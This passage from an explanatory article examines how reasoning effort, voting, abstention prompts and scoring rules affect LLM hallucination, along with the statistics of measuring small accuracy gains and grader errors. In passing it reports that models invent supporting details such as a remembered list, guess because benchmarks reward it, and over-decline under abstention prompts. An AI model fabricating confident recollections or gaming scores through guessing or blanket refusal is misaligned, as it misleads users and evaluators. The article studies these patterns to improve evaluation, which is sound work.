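Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions with shorter and longer reasoning to find out where the errors came from. For GPT-OSS-20B on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors with longer reasoning were on questions that the model had declined at low effort. On the other two sets, the share was over 85%. Where longer reasoning prevented errors, the models mostly declined the questions instead of answering them correctly. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA, 93.1% became refusals and 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became refusals.

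One question asks what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI research society. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered several years and replied that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005, repeated that year many times, and wrote that it recalled seeing Mylopoulos in the society's 2005 list. It then answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

Zhao and colleagues describe this pattern as confirmation bias, meaning that the model invents details to support its first guess. As evidence, they report that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer. The figures are consistent with a model that keeps writing long after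 it names its answer, but they don't show that it settles on an answer sooner.

Longer reasoning did correct errors on questions that needed several steps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens on FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors avoided with the larger budget became correct answers. One question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With the smaller budget, the model worked out her new birth year, ran out of tokens and answered Harold Macmillan. With the larger one, it also worked out the year she would have turned ten and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

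Voting can also reduce errors through refusals, because "I don't know" can win the vote. In the same study, a vote over 15 samples lowered GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate by eight points compared with a single sample. On SimpleQA, 73.9% of the errors that voting avoided for GPT-5 mini became refusals, compared with 96.7% for Qwen3-8B. A larger share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's avoided errors, 43.9%, became correct answers, and its accuracy rose by about four points.

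### What extra computation cannot do

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any wrapper can achieve without outside information. The proof uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a question *c*, let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *R* the final output of the wrapper. Then

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*).

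A wrapper's output cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the model does, however many times the wrapper queries the model and however it combines the replies, because every reply comes from the same fixed weights. This limit applies to long reasoning, voting, self-checking and debate between copies of one model, but not to a wrapper that includes text from a stronger model, since that text may add new facts.

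The researchers turn this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, then

probability of a correct answer ≤ (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

A stranger's birthday could fall on any of 365 dates. If a model has no information about it, the formula limits accuracy to 11.7%. The limit is loose, since a random guess is right only 0.27% of the time, but it still shows that more computation cannot make up for the missing fact. A model that answers every such question must get at least 88.3% of them wrong, and it can lower that figure only by declining to answer some.

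If the model does store the birthday, the right-hand side of the formula exceeds 1 and sets no limit, so the bound is compatible with the evidence that thinking improves recall. Computation can help a model produce facts that are already in its weights, though it adds no new ones. Calderon and colleagues found many stored facts that models could not recall directly, which leaves a lot of room for reasoning to help. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4% between its minimal and low effort settings. A modest amount of reasoning may recover most of the facts that reasoning can recover, which would explain why further effort added so little.

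The theorem does not prove that explanation, because nobody measured how much information the 14 models had about each answer. Accuracy may also have stayed flat because the models used the extra reasoning badly, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to have done when it kept returning to 2005.

A test with a search tool supports the idea that missing information was the obstacle, at least on very hard questions. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find facts from BrowseComp-Plus. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than ten percentage points.

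### Prompts that tell a model to decline

Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only when sure, an instruction that can greatly reduce how many questions a model answers. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. With it, the model answered 30.0% wrongly and 3.3% correctly. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions under this instruction, so they could score less than 20% however much they knew. The word "sure" does not specify a level of confidence, so each model applies its own threshold.

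Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a wrapper introduced by Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, sets a numerical threshold instead. Its main version makes three calls:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. It rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1.
3. If the average rating reaches the threshold, the model answers using the pieces it accepted. Otherwise the wrapper declines.

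Şenol tested it on 11 models with the multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, and on five of those models with 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions. The baseline prompt asked for reasoning and required an answer. These are the results with a threshold of 0.90, with the share of correct answers calculated from the published averages:

| | TruthfulQA, baseline | TruthfulQA, wrapper | Natural Questions, baseline | Natural Questions, wrapper |
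|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 87.6% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Precision when answering | 86.9% | 89.7% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 13.1% | 8.9% | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 78.7% | 58.8% | 55.6% |

The paper emphasises that wrong answers on *TruthfulQA* fell by 32% and that precision rose for all 11 models. But the wrapper also removed about two correct answers for every wrong one, so it is worth using on that set only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the credit for a correct one. Declining to answer can help more when a model is wrong more often, and the trade-off was much better on Natural Questions. Wrong answers there fell by 13.8 points and correct answers by only 3.2, so a penalty of about a quarter of the credit for a correct answer would justify the wrapper.

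The wrapper did better than random refusal even on *TruthfulQA*. On average, the baseline had answered 31.3% of the declined questions wrongly, compared with 13.1% of all questions. The other 68.7% of refusals replaced correct baseline answers.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Both baselines in the study had to answer every question, so we can't tell whether three calls work better than one sentence telling the model to decline unless it is 90% sure. The *TruthfulQA* scores are also strangely uniform. When answering directly, eight of the 11 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. In Gringras's tests on the same set, two models' direct scores differed by almost 30 points. When such different models score almost the same, something they share, such as the answer key or the test code, may be limiting their scores.

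The choice of questions can make a refusal prompt look perfect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a stress test that asks 100 TruthfulQA questions and leaves the space for supporting text blank. Refusal is the only response the test accepts, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. Without an instruction to decline, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo all scored 0%. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 100% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62%.

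A program that printed "ABSTAIN" for every question would also score 100%. The paper describes the test as a measure of whether models obey the instruction, and it works for that purpose. It cannot show whether a wrapper separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, because none of its questions are answerable. The paper's smaller test included only ten answerable questions, so the 10% that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrongly declined was one question.

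### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most tests give a model no reason to decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still invent answers.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of them. Later training could teach it to decline those questions instead.

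Under the usual scoring rule, a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers who use these scores to choose among models or training methods will tend to choose the ones that guess.

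To remove the incentive, the researchers propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, and stating this rule in the prompt. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering and zero by declining. The first amount is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, 75% gives three points, and 90% gives nine. Wei and colleagues had already suggested a nine-point penalty for SimpleQA. The new element is to tell the model about it, so that the model can adjust how often it declines.

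Some benchmarks reward refusals instead of penalising errors. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), each question asks for three facts about a person or thing, and a model gets one point for each correct fact or one point for declining. A model therefore maximises its score by declining when it expects to get fewer than one fact right on average. A model that declines every question still earns a third of the points, so a model's score needs to appear next to its refusal rate.

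Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They used the full SimpleQA set and a wrapper that asks the model each question twice and has it judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the wrapper returns the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer. The table shows results without and with this wrapper, before the researchers told the models about any scoring rule. The hallucination rates are calculated from the two published scores.

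| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Average score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The wrapper lowered every model's accuracy but raised every penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models.

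Stating the one-point penalty in the prompt raised the average penalised score even without the wrapper, to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.22 for Grok 4 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty did about as well as the wrapper alone, which needs two answers and a judgement. Using both raised all four scores further, to between 0.17 and 0.55.

With one exception, the models declined more often each time the stated threshold rose, but they overestimated how often they were right and still answered too many questions. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models without the wrapper scored below zero, so declining every question would have given them a higher score.

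When the researchers stated that errors carried no penalty, a modified wrapper also raised accuracy, by one or two points. Refusing to answer has no benefit under that rule, so the second step had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that a wrapper can be adapted to a stated rule, but it doesn't show that one fixed wrapper helps under every rule.

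The experiment shows that models change their behaviour when the prompt includes the scoring rule, but it does not test the historical claim that past benchmark scoring caused them to guess. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that declines appropriately when a test prompt includes the penalty for wrong answers may not do so in ordinary use.

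Telling models how errors will be scored helps separate better recall from more guessing. Under the ordinary SimpleQA prompt, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, but GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, o4-mini's lead disappeared, with GPT-5 mini scoring 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

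The instruction to guess thus raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 5.8 points without giving it any new facts. Its hallucination rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. Many wrappers promoted as improving factual accuracy have smaller reported gains. A developer can test for this effect by running the model with and without the wrapper, telling it to answer every question both times. If the gain disappears, the wrapper had only changed how often the model answers.

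## How many questions it takes to detect a small gain

A gain that remains when the model has to answer every question may still be luck. The formulas for judging this come from ordinary statistics, and most current advice on applying them to language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions the test's makers could have asked. A developer wants to know the model's score on the whole pool but can only measure its score on the sample.

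### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between those two scores. Suppose the model would get a share *p* of the pool right. A single question then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

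In the opening example of 100 questions, the scores of 41% and 44% have standard errors of 4.9 and 5.0 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the variance of their difference would be the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the three-point gain would be √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. If the wrapper had no effect, a gap of at least three points in either direction would still appear in about two tests out of three.

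More questions help slowly. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many.

### Comparing answers question by question

Adding the variances is too pessimistic when both versions answer the same questions, as they nearly always do in wrapper tests. An easy set raises both scores and a hard set lowers both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each question separately. The 100 questions might break down like this:

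| | Right with wrapper | Wrong with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Right without wrapper | 36 | 5 |
| Wrong without wrapper | 8 | 51 |

The two versions did equally well on 87 questions, so these don't contribute to the gain. On the other 13, which are called discordant, the wrapper corrected eight wrong answers and made five right answers wrong.

To get the standard error, score each question +1 if only the wrapper got it right, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain *g*. The average of their squares is the share of discordant questions *d*, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. The variance is therefore *d* − *g*², and

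SE = √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*).

With *d* = 0.13 and *g* = 0.03, the standard error is 3.6 points, about half the unpaired figure. The interval now runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant questions. If the wrapper has no effect, each of them is equally likely to favor either version, like a coin toss. With *b* questions that only the wrapper got right and *c* that only the baseline got right, the test calculates

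(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Here it is 9/13, or 0.69. An exact calculation gives the same verdict, since 13 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

No other breakdown would have made the three-point gain significant. Even fixing three answers and spoiling none would not have been enough, because three changes all go in the same direction by chance 25% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more changes.

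When developers publish only total scores, no one else can run this analysis. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, for which no question-level results were available. Even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models with neighboring scores (0.8 to 1.3 points) were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A paired test might have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

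### The sample-size formula

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a true gain of a given size. By convention, researchers plan for 80% power and a 5% significance level. The measured gain is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. It clears that line 80% of the time if the true gain is another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting *g* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

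*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*².

The table gives the number of questions needed to detect true gains of different sizes. The last column gives the number needed if each version is tested on a separate set of questions and the baseline scores 41%.

| True gain | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | Unpaired, per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,540 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,730 | 4,250 |
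| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 9,500 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 | 38,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of questions, a paired comparison needs about a fifth as many questions as an unpaired one.

The formula needs a value for *d*, which a developer can estimate from a small trial run. In the Qwen3 tests on TriviaQA, switching thinking on changed the result on 16–19% of the questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the models. At 41% accuracy, this rule of thumb implies about 24% discordant questions. Most of Wang's pairs were two different models, so a light wrapper around a single model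 may change fewer answers.

Turned around, the formula gives the minimum detectable gain, the smallest true gain that a set of a given size would find 80% of the time:

| Question set | Questions | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.2 points | 8.7 points |
| *TruthfulQA* | 817 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
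| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

These figures assume one answer per question. Under that assumption, SimpleQA Verified can detect a seven-point gain from thinking, but it would usually miss the one- or two-point gains that expert roles and step-by-step instructions tend to produce.

### Why 1.1 points was significant and 1.3 was not

When Ma and Hewitt added a step-by-step instruction to GPT-OSS-20B, the 1.1-point gain on TriviaQA was significant under McNemar's test, but the larger 1.3-point gain on Natural Questions was not. They do not state how many questions they used, but they probably used at least three times as many for TriviaQA. Its standard test set has 11,313 questions, compared with 3,610 for Natural Questions, according to *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020). TriviaQA also has larger releases,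 including one with 17,944 test questions, according to *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023).

With the standard test-set sizes, a 1.1-point gain on TriviaQA is significant if fewer than about 36% of the questions are discordant, while a 1.3-point gain on Natural Questions requires fewer than about 16%. Wang's rule of thumb predicts 24% and 21%, so the gain would be significant on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions, as published. At those rates, the standard errors would be about 0.46 points on TriviaQA and 0.77 on Natural Questions, making the gains 2.4 and 1.7 standard errors.

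GPT-5.2 gained only 1.1 points on Natural Questions, but the gain was still significant. With 3,610 questions, a gain that small is significant only if the instruction changed the result on at most about 11% of them, less than half the share that Wang's rule predicts. So the number of questions explains the difference between the two sets for GPT-OSS-20B, but a model that answers more consistently can show a significant gain on the smaller set too.

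Under the same assumptions, the confidence interval for GPT-OSS-20B's gain on Natural Questions runs from −0.2 to 2.8 points. That range includes gains larger than the one on TriviaQA, so the result is not evidence that the instruction failed on Natural Questions. Wang suggests combining results from several sets by expressing each gain in standard errors, adding them up, and dividing by the square root of the number of sets. For GPT-OSS-20B this gives (2.4 + 1.7)/√2, or 2.9, well above the 1.96 needed for significance, so the two sets together are stronger evidence of a small gain than TriviaQA alone.

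### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Even a wrapper that does nothing will produce discordant questions, because a model with a 50% chance of getting a question right will get it right in only one of two runs half the time.

Let *x* be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Miller splits the variance of the total score into two parts:

variance of the score = (Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]) / *n*.

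The first part of the variance, which Wang calls data noise, arises because some questions are harder than others and the test includes only a sample of them. The second, prediction noise, is the average variance of the model's answers to a fixed question. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance.

Asking every question *K* times and averaging the results divides the prediction noise by *K* but leaves the data noise unchanged. In this example, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

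The same applies to paired comparisons. Miller considers 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and two models whose chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5. In Miller's calculation, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation contains a small error in the data noise, and the stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers, the minimum detectable gain would still be 5.7 points, because there are only 198 questions.

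Wang measured how much repeated answers help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing while averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. A wrapper test should benefit at least as much as these comparisons between different models, because its two versions share the same weights and tend to do poorly on the same questions.

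When the number of calls is fixed, though, asking new questions is better than repeating the same ones. A thousand calls can cover 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. The prediction noise is the same either way, but the data noise is ten times larger with 100 questions. Repeated answers are most useful once a developer has run out of good questions.

Repeated runs can also create false confidence. Wang gives the example of two models that always answer the same way and score 50 and 52 on a set of 100 true-or-false questions. Every rerun reproduces the two-point gap, so the spread between runs is zero, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. An error bar based only on the variation between runs leaves out the data noise. Similarly, 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions are not 25,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question,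 then calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

Averaging many answers per question can make a very small gain statistically significant even if the gain isn't useful. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, and a wrapper raises this to 61%. With enough answers per question, the difference would be statistically significant. But taking the most common of many answers would bring accuracy close to 100% with or without the wrapper, so a service that already does this would gain almost nothing from adding it.

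### Why setting the temperature to zero does not help

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable one. Miller advises against using zero to remove prediction noise unless the developer wants to study the model at that setting.

Suppose the model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets a question right if that chance is above 50% and wrong otherwise. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise is the same as with one random answer per question, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

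Wang observed the same shift on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, its average accuracy is 67% with random sampling and 75% at temperature zero. A gain measured at temperature zero may therefore differ from the gain users get at the normal setting.

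Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large open-weight model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the results. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 completions were the same.

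*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these small numerical differences barely affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain. One different token changes the input for every token after it, so *M-GATE* (2026) predicts the most variation from reasoning models. Some of these models do not accept a temperature of zero.

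*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and their standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points at temperature zero. Short factual answers probably vary less, because they take far less text than coding tasks. A developer can check by running the baseline twice and counting the questions on which the two runs give different answers.

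### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. When several questions share a source, such as a passage or a template, a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right, so each extra question adds less information. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled it to 1.34 points.

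Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by testing a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each problem template. Across 1,000 random draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases. They contained the true score in 99% of the draws from 100 templates but in only 51% of the draws from ten.

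Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of questions per source and *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions they are worth. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 for the templates. With ten variants per template the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. Correlations can be much weaker. For SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are code repositories, the typical figure was about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two repositories were still worth about 26 randomly chosen ones.

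Factual question sets have clusters too. The ten questions that Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact form a cluster, and so do SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian founding dates. A paired comparison is affected by correlation between the changes a wrapper causes, not between the scores themselves. Clustering matters little if the wrapper fixes some founding dates and spoils others at random, but if it leads the model to guess a different century for all of them, the SimpleQA score could move by up to 2.8 points.

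Miller's clustered standard error covers this case. Let *D* be the difference on one question (+1, 0 or −1) and *g* the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations *D* − *g* within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ over questions in the cluster of (*D* − *g*))²).

The standard error then increases when changes within a cluster go in the same direction, but not when they cancel out. The method needs a fair number of clusters. Qiu tried a similar correction that resamples whole templates, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

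### When the normal approximation fails

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval assumes that scores would follow a bell curve if the test were repeated many times. This is a good approximation for large sets of questions, and Miller's recommendations rely on it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of models with known accuracy, from 0% to 100%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. The 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

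The approximation fails at the extremes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has no width and implies that the model never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either that or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. The choice matters little for scores near the middle. For 44 out of 100, the usual formula gives 34.3% to 53.7% and the Wilson formula gives 34.7% to 53.8%.

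The normal approximation becomes unreliable at larger test sizes in paired comparisons, because only the discordant questions count, those answered correctly either with the wrapper or without it but not both. Suppose a wrapper fixes five of 100 answers and spoils none. The approximation gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero, so the gain looks significant. But if the wrapper had no real effect, all five changes would still go the same way 6.25% of the time, so the exact test finds no significant gain at the 5% level. Chandrahas's software uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant questions and the approximation otherwise. If a wrapper made 10% of the questions discordant, a test would need 250 questions to reach 25 discordant ones.

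The F-scores on many factuality leaderboards need separate treatment because they are not simple averages over questions. For a closely related F-score, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals computed by resampling the test results many times (the bootstrap) were too narrow on small test sets, while Bayesian intervals had about the right width.

### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

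A small test usually misses a real gain. When it finds one, it tends to exaggerate the size, because only an unusually large measured gain can reach significance. The table uses the normal approximation to show this for a wrapper with a true gain of two points, when 10% of the questions are discordant.

| Questions | Chance of a significant gain | Smallest gain that is significant | Average of the significant gains |
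|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19% | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 52% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,950 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If a wrapper truly adds two points, every significant result on 300 questions overstates the gain by at least 1.6 points, and the average one more than doubles it. If developers publish only their significant results, readers will see gains of four or five points. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash an engineering role produced a measured gain of 8.9 points, but this was one of the largest among many comparisons on 300 questions, so the true gain is probably smaller.

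Jarmak describes a test of two versions of a coding agent on five tasks. In a single run, one version led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each version, the overall lead was 0.0035 and no longer distinguishable from zero. On the task that had produced most of the lead, the two versions scored the same in every run.

Jarmak recommends deciding before the test how large a gain would justify using the new version, then choosing enough questions to detect a gain of that size. Calculating the power afterwards from the measured gain is circular, since a lucky result makes the test look more powerful than it was. If a properly planned test detects no gain, the developer can say how large a gain it would probably have detected. The 100-question test in the opening example rules out little, because its paired interval includes a gain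 of ten points.

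## Errors and inconsistency in the grader

The formulas for sampling error assume that every verdict is correct, but graders make mistakes. A grader can be inconsistent, marking the same answer right in one run and wrong in the next. It can also be biased, for example by accepting answers that are only nearly right. This bias can differ between the two conditions, for example if the grader accepts more wrong answers when the wrapper makes them longer.

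A grader's random errors tend to cancel over many questions or repeated grading of the same answers, but systematic errors do not. Grading the answers again repeats a systematic error, and adding questions produces more errors of the same kind. If the error is the same in both conditions, it distorts the two scores more than the difference between them. If the grader treats the conditions differently, it can produce an apparent gain where none exists.

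### How grading errors create a false gain

Suppose a model answers every question and gets a share *p* right. The grader accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones. The measured score is the sum of the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it fails to reject:

measured score = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If *s* and *r* are the same with and without the wrapper, subtracting one score from the other gives

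measured gain = true gain × (*s* + *r* − 1).

Equal errors therefore shrink a gain. A grader that is 98% accurate on both correct and wrong answers reduces a three-point gain to 2.9 points. The simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) use a much worse grader, which accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. It would inflate the opening example's true scores of 41% and 44% to 54.6% and 56.4%, and shrink the gain to 1.8 points. If the share of discordant questions stayed the same, detecting the smaller gain would take nearly three times as many questions.

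Unequal errors are more dangerous. In this example, the wrapper has no effect on accuracy but makes the answers longer, and the grader misses more of the mistakes in long answers:

| | Model alone | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 98% | 94% |
| Points from correct answers | 49 | 49 |
| Points from wrong answers | 1 | 3 |
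| Measured score | 50% | 52% |

The false gain equals the difference between the two conditions in how often the grader accepts wrong answers, multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. The same grader would produce a false gain of 3.2 points on a harder set where true accuracy is 20%. A larger test narrows the confidence interval without removing this error.

Longer answers are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues graded the same replies several times and read the ones whose grades varied most. Some of these replies were correct but added information or corrected an assumption in the question. Others gave a number that was only approximately right. A wrapper that makes the model explain itself is likely to produce more replies of the first kind.

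### Grading short factual answers

On short answers, graders' verdicts rarely differ from people's. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies to SimpleQA questions, 100 from each of the three categories, and disagreed with two of the grades. That is an error rate of 0.7%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.4%. The upper end is as large as many of the gains from wrappers.

Their check of the question set gives a second estimate of grader error. The grader wrongly rejected 15 of roughly 960 correct human answers, or 1.6%. But the check covered only rejected answers, so it does not measure how often the grader accepts wrong ones, the error that produced the false gain above.

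*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared three graders on about 3,300 replies from open-weight models, most of them small. The main grader was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the second was GPT-OSS-20B, and the third was a fixed rule that checked for the reference answer or a listed alternative. When both language models classified a reply as an attempt to answer, they agreed on whether it was correct 98.2% of the time. The rule agreed with the main grader 92.9% of the time.

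Two language models can agree on a grade and both be wrong, so Moon also labelled replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. On a random sample of 240 replies, the main grader matched the final labels for 97.1%, GPT-OSS-20B for 95.4% and the rule for 83.8%. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it was the least accurate of the three. Using it in place of the main grader would have changed the outcome of two of the study's hypothesis tests.

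Graders must also decide whether a reply counts as an answer. Moon compared the main grader's judgment with a rule based on whether the first sentence contained a refusal phrase. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, switching between the two methods changed the average score by 0.27 points per question when each wrong answer lost three points. A wrapper that encourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" could therefore shift a penalized score without changing any answer.

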